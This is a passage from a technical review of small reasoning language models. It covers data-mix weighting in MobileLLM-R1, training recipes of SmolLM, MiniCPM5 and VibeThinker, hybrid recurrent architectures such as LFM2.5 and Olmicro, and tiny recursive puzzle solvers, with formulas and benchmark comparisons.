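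$$w_g = \frac{\rho_g}{\sum_{g'} \rho_{g'}}, \qquad \rho_g = \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{x \in g} s_x\, I_{\text{joint}}(x)$$

where $s_x$ is the length of example $x$ in tokens and $N_g$ is the number of tokens in the dataset. In other words, $\rho_g$ is the average influence per token, and each dataset's share is proportional to it.

Suppose a mathematics dataset consists of two pages. One has 100 tokens and influences of 0.1 on code, 0.6 on mathematics and 0.1 on knowledge, for a total of 0.8. The other has 300 tokens and a total influence of 0.4. The dataset's average influence per token is (100 × 0.8 + 300 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.5. If a web dataset averages 0.4 and a code dataset 0.1, the three averages add up to 1.0, so the mathematics dataset gets 50% of the token budget, the web dataset 40% and the code dataset 10%. With a budget of 2 trillion tokens, the mathematics dataset would supply 1 trillion.

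The weighted mix gave a lower loss than uniform sampling on code, mathematics and general benchmarks, none of which were used to calculate the weights. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though, and a hand-tuned mix would have been a harder test. The method is also somewhat circular. The probes contain excerpts from the datasets being weighted, so a dataset can score well partly because it helps a model predict more text of the same kind.

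All the data selection, including the runs that left out a dataset, took about 6,800 GPU-hours, compared with 38,600 for training. Someone who reuses the published ratios doesn't have to repeat the selection.

### How the mix changes during training

Pretraining had two phases of 2 trillion tokens each, and mid-training had two of 100 billion each. The emphasis shifted between subjects, as the sums of the published shares for each subject show.

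| Phase | Web pages | Mathematics | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first half | 63.8% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 16.4% |
| Pretraining, second half | 54.8% | 35.6% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Mid-training, first half | 37.0% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 20.3% |
| Mid-training, second half | 6.5% | 48.5% | 38.8% | 6.2% |

Code almost disappears from the data in the second half of pretraining, then returns in mid-training. Zhao and colleagues say they deliberately shifted towards reasoning text, so the ratios probably reflect their judgement as well as the formula.

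The formula doesn't account for how much text a dataset contains, so a small dataset can receive a large share and be repeated many times. OpenWebMath has only 12.6 billion tokens but supplied 6.9% of the first half of pretraining and 23.3% of the second, about 605 billion tokens in total, or 48 passes. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, tried to stay near four or five passes for most datasets, and in one of their experiments a mathematics collection stopped helping after roughly ten. MobileLLM-R1's results suggest that so much repetition isn't ruinous, but nobody has shown that the last thirty passes were useful. Pretraining used about 1.8 trillion tokens of distinct text, less than half of the 4.2 trillion in the comparison with Qwen3.

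In mid-training, Zhao and colleagues used the model itself to score each example's influence. They discarded examples that scored zero or below, recalculated the shares, trained on 100 billion tokens and repeated the process with the updated model. After two rounds, most examples scored zero or below, which they interpret to mean that the model had little left to learn from the data. Models trained on the filtered data scored higher on the knowledge test MMLU throughout than models trained on the unfiltered data.

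At this stage, MobileLLM-R1 also learned from a teacher model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gave to all possible next tokens, rather than just to predict the token that came next in the text. The filtered data still had an advantage when the teacher was used, but a smaller one. The count of 4.2 trillion tokens does not include the teacher's own training data.

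The second half of MobileLLM-R1's mid-training includes the training portions of eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. They make up 0.97% of the mix, or nearly a billion tokens. Zhao and colleagues write that their approach works without exposing any benchmark data during training, which may be true of pretraining but is not true of mid-training. Using training portions is common and is not contamination in the usual sense, since the test questions are separate, but it gives the model practice at the format of some of the tests that Zhao and colleagues report.

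Fine-tuning used existing datasets, without influence scores. The model first made two passes over 866,000 general instructions with answers from the Tülu 3 collection. It then made four passes over 6.2 million long worked solutions written by larger models. About 3.2 million were in mathematics, 2.2 million in programming and 0.8 million in science.

### Results against other small models

Before fine-tuning, the 950-million-parameter model scored 61.6% on GSM8K and 46.3% on HumanEval. OLMo-2 scored 39.8% and 6.7%, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 60.9% and 30.5%. Zhao and colleagues report only 0.6% on HumanEval for SmolLM2, whereas Ben Allal and colleagues measured 22.6% for the same model. The two papers agree to within two points on HumanEval for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so one of the SmolLM2 measurements is probably wrong. Even if the higher figure is correct, MobileLLM-R1 scored about twice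 as high as SmolLM2.

The next table lists the finished models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems selected from MATH, and "long reasoning" means training on long step-by-step solutions like those used for MobileLLM-R1.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Long reasoning | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 (0.95) | Yes | 74.0% | 67.5% | 15.5% | 16.3% | 19.9% |
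| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Yes | 73.0% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| OLMo-2 (1.48) | No | 19.2% | 69.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.71) | No | 19.2% | 41.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.54) | Yes | 83.2% | 77.3% | 29.1% | 23.4% | 19.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron (1.54) | Yes | 83.4% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 40.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (2.03) | Yes | 89.4% | 90.3% | 47.0% | 37.0% | 29.8% |

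It is fair to describe MobileLLM-R1 as on par with Qwen3-0.6B overall. It is ahead in programming and on AIME 2024, about level on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, and almost 12 points behind on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, it was also behind on MMLU, with 47.4% to Qwen3-0.6B's 52.4%. This comparison is fairer than the ones with OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 because both models had reasoning training, but MobileLLM-R1 has about 60% more parameters, so each token takes more computation to process. It was trained on about an eighth as many tokens as Qwen3-0.6B, but its training took a little under a fifth of the computation, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens.

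### How much of the AIME gap comes from pretraining

Every model in the table that was trained to reason at length scores above 10% on both AIME exams, and the two without that training score below 1%. One of those two, OLMo-2, had some reinforcement learning but had not learned to write long solutions. The gap between MobileLLM-R1's 15.5% and OLMo-2's 0.6% therefore can't show that MobileLLM-R1's pretraining data was better.

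Zhao and colleagues ran a much better comparison. They took the rival models and a version of MobileLLM-R1 that had received only general instruction training, and trained them all on the same reasoning data for one pass instead of four.

| Model | MATH, as released | MATH, same reasoning data | GSM8K, same reasoning data | LiveCodeBench, same reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 74.0% | 57.8% | 68.5% | 13.7% |
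| OLMo-2-1.48B | 19.2% | 53.0% | 58.8% | 11.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 50.5% | 7.4% |

As released, MobileLLM-R1 leads both OLMo-2 and SmolLM2 on MATH by about 55 points. With equal reasoning training, its lead shrinks to 5 points over OLMo-2 and 16 over SmolLM2. So the later reasoning data accounts for roughly nine tenths of the gap with OLMo-2 and seven tenths of the gap with SmolLM2. Zhao and colleagues don't give AIME scores for this comparison, but OLMo-2's score would very likely have risen well above 0.6%.

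A lead of 5 to 16 points over models 1.5 to nearly 2 times as large is still a good result, and on GSM8K the leads are 10 and 18 points. These leads reflect everything that came before the reasoning data, including the choice of datasets, the filtering, the Llama teacher, the training on benchmark training questions and the architecture. No experiment isolates how much the mixing formula contributed to the final scores.

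The pretraining advantage is proportionally larger at 360 million parameters. After the same reasoning training, MobileLLM-R1 scored 19.2% on MATH and SmolLM2 scored 5.2%. At 140 million parameters, both scored below 5%. Long solutions may not suit models this small. MobileLLM-R1's GSM8K score fell after fine-tuning, from 39.4% to 24.5% at 360 million parameters and from 16.3% to 4.1% at 140 million. Part of that drop may come from the prompts, since the test before fine-tuning included eight worked examples and the test after it included none.

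The type of reasoning data also matters a great deal. After one pass over only the mathematics solutions, the 950-million-parameter model scored 57.4% on MATH and zero on LiveCodeBench. With only the programming solutions, it scored 16.2% and 12.0%, respectively. Combining the two lowered its MMLU score to 40.4%, compared with 45.6% after science solutions alone. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model with so little capacity forgets facts as it learns procedures. Repetition helped here too, with the finished model reaching 74.0% on MATH after four passes over all three subjects, 16 points more than after one pass.

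The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with 100 training steps on mathematics problems. It raised the score of the model without the reasoning data to only 57.0%, compared with 74.0% for the fine-tuned model. (The paper labels both figures GSM8K, but its results table lists 74.0% as the fine-tuned model's MATH-500 score.) Reinforcement learning on top of the fine-tuned model brought no significant gain. A hundred steps is a short trial, so this is weak evidence about what longer training could do.

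### Other open recipes: SmolLM2, SmolLM3 and MiniCPM5

SmolLM2 is the clearest contrast in method with MobileLLM-R1, because Ben Allal and colleagues adjusted its data by hand during training. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model once, on 11 trillion tokens, for about $250,000 in computing. After each stage, they tested the model and changed the data mix to address its weaknesses.

After 6 trillion tokens without any mathematics datasets, the average score on mathematics tests was 3.2%. Another two trillion tokens, with OpenWebMath at 5% of the mix, raised it only to 3.7%. A larger collection brought it to 7.3%. In the last trillion tokens they introduced FineMath, their own selection of web pages with step-by-step reasoning at school level, and the average rose to 22.1%. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, also fell to zero in that stage,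 and scores in all other subjects rose too, so FineMath can't account for the whole increase.

A separate experiment supports FineMath more directly. Ben Allal and colleagues took one partly trained model and continued training it on different mathematics collections, for 60 billion tokens each. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 10% with OpenWebMath and 14% with a larger collection called InfiMM-WebMath, while the best part of FineMath roughly doubled the InfiMM-WebMath score. MobileLLM-R1's second half of pretraining contains almost three times as much OpenWebMath as FineMath (23.3% against 8.0%). Apparently, the pages that most influence probe text are not the ones that most improve accuracy on school problems. Zhao and colleagues care about that accuracy, so they might have done better with more FineMath, though no one has tested this.

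Hugging Face's next model, *SmolLM3* (2025), had three billion parameters and included reasoning training. It was first pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages, during which web text fell from 85% to 63% of the mix, code rose from 12% to 24% and mathematics rose from 3% to 13%. Hugging Face chose these ratios through trial runs of 50 to 100 billion tokens on models of the same size. The model then trained on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text (four passes over 35 billion), some of it written by DeepSeek-R1. A smaller fine-tuning stage followed, using data that included answers from Qwen3-32B.

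Users can turn SmolLM3's long reasoning on or off, so the same model can be tested both ways. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 and 30.0% on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on, and 9.3% and 15.2% with it off. Its 36.7% is more than twice MobileLLM-R1's AIME score, but SmolLM3 has three times the parameters and was trained on well over twice as many tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured about the same AIME score, 37.0%, for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, so open data did not yet fully match Qwen's private collection.

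More recent recipes involve much more training after pretraining. In 2026, OpenBMB released *MiniCPM5 1B*, a model with 1.08 billion parameters, along with its pretraining and fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning alone used 400 billion tokens, twice as many as all of MobileLLM-R1's mid-training. OpenBMB then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and other subjects. It distilled the specialists into a single model by having that model write its own answers and training it to match the specialists' probabilities at each token.

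OpenBMB reports that these last steps raised the average score in mathematics, programming and instruction-following by about 16 points. They also cut the share of answers that reached the length limit by about 29 percentage points, so part of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers. The 100-step trial on MobileLLM-R1, a model of almost the same size, had a very different outcome.

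## LFM2.5, Olmicro and recurrent puzzle solvers: what architecture adds

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, the successive stages of calculation that each token passes through. MobileLLM-R1's developers credited its results mainly to data, but it also differed from its rivals in architecture, and no experiment separated the effects of the two. A better architecture can make a model more accurate for the same parameters and training data, or let it run faster and in less memory at the same accuracy. For small models, the gains in speed and memory are well documented, but the evidence for gains in accuracy is thin.

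### Design choices at this size

Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is how many numbers it uses to represent a token.

A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, so halving the width allows about four times as many layers for the same number of parameters. More layers allow more successive steps of processing, which should help with reasoning. But layers run one after another, so a deep model takes longer over each token. Olmicro, a set of small models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 10 layers at 275 million parameters and 30 at 2.7 billion. According to Park's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of its technical report, Ai2 made the feed-forward parts unusually wide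 because adding layers slows small models more. Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, gave its LFM2 models 16 layers at 350 million, 700 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and varied the width. Its 2.6-billion-parameter model is as wide as the 1.2-billion one but has 30 layers. Both developers designed for speed, so their choices are weak evidence about which shape is more accurate.

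Sharing embeddings saves parameters. A model uses a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry to turn tokens into vectors, and it can reuse that table to turn its final vector into probabilities for the next token instead of storing a second one. The 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2 has 65,536 vocabulary entries and a width of 2,048, so a table takes 134 million parameters. Its published layer sizes add up to about 1.04 billion parameters and its total is 1.17 billion, which leaves room for only one table. A second would make the model 11% larger, and the 350-million-parameter version 19% larger.

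The other choices concern attention. For every token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then mixes those tokens' values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries. To avoid recomputing the old keys and values at every step, the program stores them in a cache, which grows with each token. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values.

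A designer can also replace some attention layers with something cheaper. LFM2 uses gated short convolutions, which the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) defines as

$$(B, C, \tilde h) = \mathrm{Linear}(h), \qquad o = \mathrm{Linear}_{\mathrm{out}}\big(C \odot \mathrm{Conv}_3(B \odot \tilde h)\big)$$

The layer turns each token's vector $h$ into three vectors. Two of them, $B$ and $C$, are gates, which strengthen or weaken each number by multiplication (written $\odot$). The convolution mixes each number with the corresponding numbers for the previous two tokens. Ten such layers in a row reach back only 20 tokens, so information from earlier tokens has to come through the remaining attention layers.

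Recurrent layers can draw on text from further back. Olmicro's are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size block of numbers, the state, and update it at every token. *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) explains that the total computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and its memory grows in proportion to the length. With recurrent layers of this type, computation grows only in proportion to the length and memory stays constant. However, Ai2 notes that a fixed-size state has to compress the past, which can make it hard to retrieve an exact detail from much earlier, such as an intermediate result in a long calculation. Hybrid models therefore keep some attention layers. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese model families, have one attention layer for every three recurrent layers.

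### The memory that 32,000 tokens of reasoning need

Models that reason at length write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the cache has to hold keys and values for all of them. With $A$ attention layers, $g$ sets of keys and values per layer, $s$ numbers in each key or value, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens, its size is

$$M = 2 \cdot A \cdot g \cdot s \cdot b \cdot T$$

where the 2 counts keys and values. The 1.2-billion LFM2 has 32 heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, each key or value has 64 numbers, and a number takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. One attention layer therefore stores 2 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 2,048 bytes per token, or 66 MB for 32,000 tokens. The table compares the released model with two imaginary versions that have attention in every layer.

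| Version of the 1.2-billion model | Cache at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| 16 attention layers, no sharing between heads | 4.19 GB |
| 16 attention layers, grouped queries | 1.05 GB |
| 6 attention layers with grouped queries, 10 convolutions (as released) | 0.39 GB |

The convolutions need to store only the last two tokens, which takes about 80 kilobytes for all ten layers. Replacing attention with convolutions saves about 0.66 GB, which matters on a phone with 8 GB. But grouped-query attention saves almost five times as much, and ordinary transformers can use it too.

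### LFM2.5

Liquid AI chose this layout through an automated search. The search built candidate models from many kinds of layer, ran them on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop, and discarded those that were too slow or used too much memory. It trained promising ones and scored them on more than 50 internal tests. The search repeatedly selected short convolutions with a few attention layers. Adding recurrent layers didn't improve overall quality and usually made the model slower or larger. This is a useful negative result, but the account of the search gives no scores for the rejected designs. The search also compared candidates under the same limits on time and memory, so its results don't show that the chosen layout is more accurate per parameter.

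LFM2.5 keeps its predecessor's architecture but increases pretraining from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January 2026, presents a reasoning model with 1.2 billion parameters, 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers. The company reports that the model runs in under 900 MB of memory on a phone. On a Galaxy S25 Ultra, with parameters compressed to about four bits each, it used 719 MB and generated 70 tokens a second.

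Those measurements used a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, for which the cache takes about 14 MB. A 32,000-token chain of reasoning would bring total memory use to about 1.1 GB at 16-bit precision, and generating it at 70 tokens a second would take more than seven minutes. Liquid AI lists 1,600 MB for the full context on an AMD chip with different software. In that setup, generation slowed fairly mildly as the context filled, from about 60 tokens a second to 46.

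In Liquid AI's tests, the model wrote tokens about twice as fast as Qwen3-1.7B and used around 45% less memory, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Much of that difference comes from size, since Qwen3-1.7B is about one and a half times as large. The earlier LFM2 tests include a fairer comparison, with Llama-3.2-1B. On a phone, LFM2-1.2B wrote 28% more tokens a second than Llama after a 1,000-token prompt and 47% more after a 4,000-token prompt. A smaller cache should produce a lead that grows like this with the length of the text. But Google's Gemma-3-1B, which has no convolution layers of this kind, was about as fast as LFM2-1.2B after the short prompt and 21% faster after the long one.

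The next table gives Liquid AI's own scores. For the two reasoning models they are averages over five runs.

| Test | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6% | 85.6% | 64.5% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 63.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.7% | 36.3% | 14.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 49.7% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
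| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.4% | 71.7% | 86.2% |

Which model leads on MATH-500 depends on who tested Qwen3-1.7B. Zhao and colleagues measured it at 89.4% on MATH-500 and 90.3% on GSM8K when they compared it with MobileLLM-R1, and those scores put Qwen ahead on both. The two teams' results agree to within a point on AIME 2025. Different prompts and answer-extraction programs could easily explain their other differences.

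Even so, coming close to Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics is impressive for a model this much smaller. The result can't be attributed to the architecture, because the two models were trained on different private data. LFM2 also learned from a teacher during pretraining, the company's own 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison with LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, in the last column, is more informative. That model has the same layers but no training to reason at length, and it scores 18 points lower on AIME 2025 and 25 lower on MATH-500. The VibeThinker models, which do far better on contest mathematics, use a conventional transformer.

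Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* followed in August 2026. It has 22 convolution layers and 8 attention layers, and was pretrained on 34 trillion tokens. The company reports scores of 51.9% on AIME 2025, between Qwen3.5-4B (49.3%) and Qwen3.5-9B (56.1%), and 59.4% on LiveCodeBench, below both (60.9% and 69.9%). It also reports memory use under 2.5 GB, but if the model keeps its predecessor's attention dimensions, filling its 131,072-token context would add 2.1 GB of cache to roughly 1.5 GB of compressed parameters.

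Liquid AI also says the 2.6-billion model leads on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Liquid AI's detailed scores show that the model answered only 8% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-4B, but led because it much more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. This behaviour is valuable, but it comes from training rather than architecture. Storing facts seems to depend more on parameter count, and the company advises against using either LFM2.5 model for knowledge-heavy tasks.

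### Hybrids against ordinary transformers

IBM's Granite 4.0 family allows a closer comparison because it includes a standard transformer and a hybrid of the same nominal size. The hybrid, marked H, replaces some attention layers with Mamba layers, another type of recurrent layer. Liquid AI tested both models. Speeds are given in tokens generated per second after prompts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens.

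| | Granite-4.0-1B | Granite-4.0-H-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, short prompt | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| Phone, long prompt | 25.0 | 44.1 |
| Laptop, short prompt | 64.5 | 59.6 |
| Laptop, long prompt | 43.6 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| MATH-500 | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.5% | 27.6% |

The hybrid is slightly slower on the laptop after a short prompt and much faster on both devices after a long one. Their accuracy is similar. The hybrid leads on five of the nine tests Liquid AI ran, mostly by small margins, and trails on the other four. If the two models had much the same training, as their shared name suggests, then the hybrid architecture improved speed on long texts but did not clearly improve accuracy.

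The best evidence that hybrids can also be more accurate comes from Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026, though at 7 billion parameters it is too large to count as small. It closely follows Ai2's earlier transformer, Olmo 3, but replaces the layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens with Gated DeltaNet. Ai2 (2026) reports that the hybrid trained as fast as Olmo 3 and did better in every main area of testing after mid-training. Ai2 also improved the data mix, so the comparison doesn't quite hold the data fixed.

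Ai2's smaller scaling experiments were more tightly controlled. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* ranks hybrids with Gated DeltaNet first, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet models, standard transformers, and hybrids with Mamba layers. Mamba's low rank fits the Granite result. Because one kind of hybrid ranked above standard transformers and the other below, hybrids as a group can't be called better or worse.

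Small models appear to gain less from Gated DeltaNet than large ones do. Skila AI's *AI2's OLMo Hybrid Trained in 6 Days on 512 GPUs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model matches transformers trained on about twice as much data, but that the data saving falls to a factor of 1.3 at one billion parameters. A hybrid of that size would need about 23% fewer tokens to reach the same level. For comparison, Liquid AI nearly tripled its pretraining data between LFM2 and LFM2.5.

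The gain also did not carry over cleanly to reasoning. After further training with Ai2's existing methods, Olmo Hybrid beat the standard transformer on knowledge tests but did worse on extended reasoning, according to a summary of the Interconnects post by Rosa Del Mar (2026). The summary's leading explanation is that solutions written by transformer teachers suit a hybrid student less well than a transformer student. Since most of a small model's contest score comes from training on such solutions, the poorer fit could cancel a modest advantage from pretraining.

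### Olmicro

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a research tool, with training data, code and 1,707 intermediate versions. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models (models without fine-tuning) of 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. All have four Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, for each attention layer. The recurrent layers process tokens in order, so the models need no separate signal for token order.

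All five models were trained with the same recipe. Pretraining used about 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Each model then had 100 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion to extend its context to 64,000 tokens. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports Ai2's estimate that the largest model needs about 1.7 GB for its cache and recurrent state at that length. The same model with attention in every layer would need 8.1 GB, about all the memory an iPhone 17 has. Ai2 calculated these figures from the models' settings and did not measure them on a device.

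The 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own collection of tests, close to SmolLM3's 56.7, after training on less than half as many tokens. But SmolLM3 was trained on different data, and Olmicro includes no ordinary transformer trained by the same recipe, so the comparison does not establish that architecture produced an accuracy gain like the one Ai2 found with Olmo Hybrid. Among models with a similar computing budget, only Falcon-H1 scored higher. Park notes that Olmicro is behind both Falcon-H1 and Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics and code.

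The suite is better at showing the effect of scale. Average scores rise from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, and a line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. The larger models were also trained on more tokens, so the line reflects the combined effect of more parameters and more data.

Base scores are a poor guide to reasoning after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500, a gain far larger than most gaps between base models of this size. Another model with the same base score might gain much more or less. Ai2 also reports 35% on AIME 2026 after further training, but it released neither those trained models nor the code for that stage. Outsiders can apply their own training to any of the five sizes to see how much each one gains. They would first have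 to train a matching transformer to learn what the hybrid layers contribute.

### Recurrent puzzle solvers

Some much smaller networks reuse the same few layers many times, which adds depth without adding parameters. They also don't write out their reasoning. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) presented in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*. It has two layers and 7 million parameters, about 170 times fewer than LFM2.5-1.2B.

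The network holds three things: the question $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working values $z$. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes, it first updates the working values several times and then revises the answer:

$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z) \ \text{ repeated } n \text{ times}, \qquad \text{then } \ y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

$f$ is the same small network throughout. The whole cycle runs up to 16 times, and each run can correct mistakes from the previous one.

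The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. It outscored general models of the time such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the comparison was somewhat uneven because the small network had been trained specifically for such puzzles.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that the results depend on the architecture but also on heavy data augmentation (training on altered copies of each puzzle), corrections at every round of training, and combining many attempts at test time. The Tiny Recursive Model simplified the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had two networks running at different speeds. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) collects several analyses which suggest that this hierarchy was unnecessary. One found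 that the lower network alone does about as well, and another traced the ARC-AGI performance mainly to the outer loop that keeps revising the answer.

These networks take in a Sudoku, a maze or a grid and return a completed one, and none is a general language model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from about a thousand examples, with no pretraining on text. They couldn't attempt the GSM8K soda problem, which requires reading English and knowing that a 12-pack holds 12 cans. Hard Sudoku needs many steps of inference but very little knowledge, which is probably why so few parameters are enough.

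In August 2026, Pathway, a company developing alternatives to the transformer, reported results for BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model that also reasons internally instead of in text. According to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, it solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts at each. Pathway calculates the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.008, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 97–98% at $0.50 to $0.60. BDH-CQ is very cheap for its score, but the Tiny Recursive Model has a higher reported score with about a twentieth of the parameters. Pathway says that its approach follows the usual scaling laws in early experiments at 1 to 600 billion parameters, and it lists mathematical reasoning among its next goals.

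## VibeThinker: distillation and reinforcement learning at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters

The best contest scores by small solvers come from ordinary transformers. Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, took two of Alibaba's pretrained models and changed only the training after pretraining. VibeThinker-1.5B, from November 2025, beat the original DeepSeek-R1, a model over 400 times larger, on three mathematics contests. VibeThinker-3B, from June 2026, scored close to the leading models of the preceding months in mathematics and programming. Both models first learned to imitate worked solutions and then improved through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yet other researchers have found that small models can learn poorly from the long solutions of strong teacher models.

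### VibeThinker-1.5B and its forerunners

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from January 2025, learned to reason purely by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Researchers at UC Berkeley then trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce DeepScaleR. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) compares both models with VibeThinker-1.5B.

| Model (billions of parameters) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond |
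|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, VibeThinker's base model (1.5) | 6.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5) | 28.5% | 22.7% | 16.8% | 15.9% |
| DeepScaleR (1.5) | 43.1% | 31.5% | | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (1.7) | 48.3% | 36.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B (1.5) | 80.3% | 74.4% | 55.9% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (671) | 79.8% | 70.0% | 65.9% | 71.5% |

VibeThinker-1.5B has the same architecture and pretraining as its base model, so the whole rise from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025 came from later training. Xu and colleagues note that many academic teams have fine-tuned the same base model and scored well below 20% on AIME 2024, so starting from a good base model wasn't enough.

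VibeThinker's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 does not extend to programming, where R1 leads by 10 points, or to GPQA-Diamond, where it leads by 25. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 had already reached 87.5% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, three of the models score below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. Part of VibeThinker's 30-point rise on that test may therefore come from learning to answer in the required form.

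Training VibeThinker took about 3,900 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s, or $7,800 at $2 an hour. By the same accounting, DeepScaleR cost $4,500 and DeepSeek-R1 $294,000. The VibeThinker figure covers the computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not Alibaba's pretraining or the work of creating the public datasets that supplied most of the training examples.

### Questions and solutions for the 3-billion model

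In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the larger model from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba's Qwen team had trained mainly for programming. The Qwen team gives the base model's size as 3.09 billion parameters, of which 2.77 billion are outside the embedding table.

The Weibo team first collected mathematics problems with trustworthy answers and programming problems with reliable tests, so that a program could check the solutions. They rewrote these seed questions to combine concepts differently, change the constraints or ask for something else. The rewritten questions had no answer key, so strong teacher models answered each one several times and the majority answer became the key. This lets the training set grow well beyond the available problems, but if most of the attempts reach the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the key.

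Teachers then wrote several complete solutions to each question. The team kept the different approaches instead of picking a single solution, then applied three filters.

- A text filter removed repetitive or formulaic samples, along with any that shared word sequences with the test sets.
- Language models rejected questions that were incomplete, illogical or unreasonable.
- A correctness filter checked final answers, ran code against tests and used majority votes by language models to discard solutions with evidently invalid steps.

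The last filter checks the steps as well as the final answer, so how well it works depends on how well the voting models judge reasoning.

Fine-tuning had two stages. In the first, the model trained for five passes over the whole filtered collection, which covers mathematics, programming, science, conversation and instruction following. In the second, it trained for two more passes over a difficult subset. To build that subset, the team dropped every solution shorter than 5,000 tokens, then had the model's smaller predecessor, VibeThinker-1.5B, try each remaining question eight times and kept the questions it got wrong at least six times.

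### Merging checkpoints for variety

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and continue with the most accurate one. Xu and colleagues instead choose the checkpoint with the highest pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K tries.

Suppose one checkpoint always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, while a second solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four tries per problem, the first still solves 50% of the problems, but the second solves about 94%. The second is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely and so can't help with a problem the model never solves.

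The team measures pass@K separately for each subject, takes the best checkpoint for each and averages their parameters. For VibeThinker-1.5B, the subjects were algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, with equal weights:

$$M_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(M_{\text{algebra}} + M_{\text{geometry}} + M_{\text{calculus}} + M_{\text{statistics}}\right)$$

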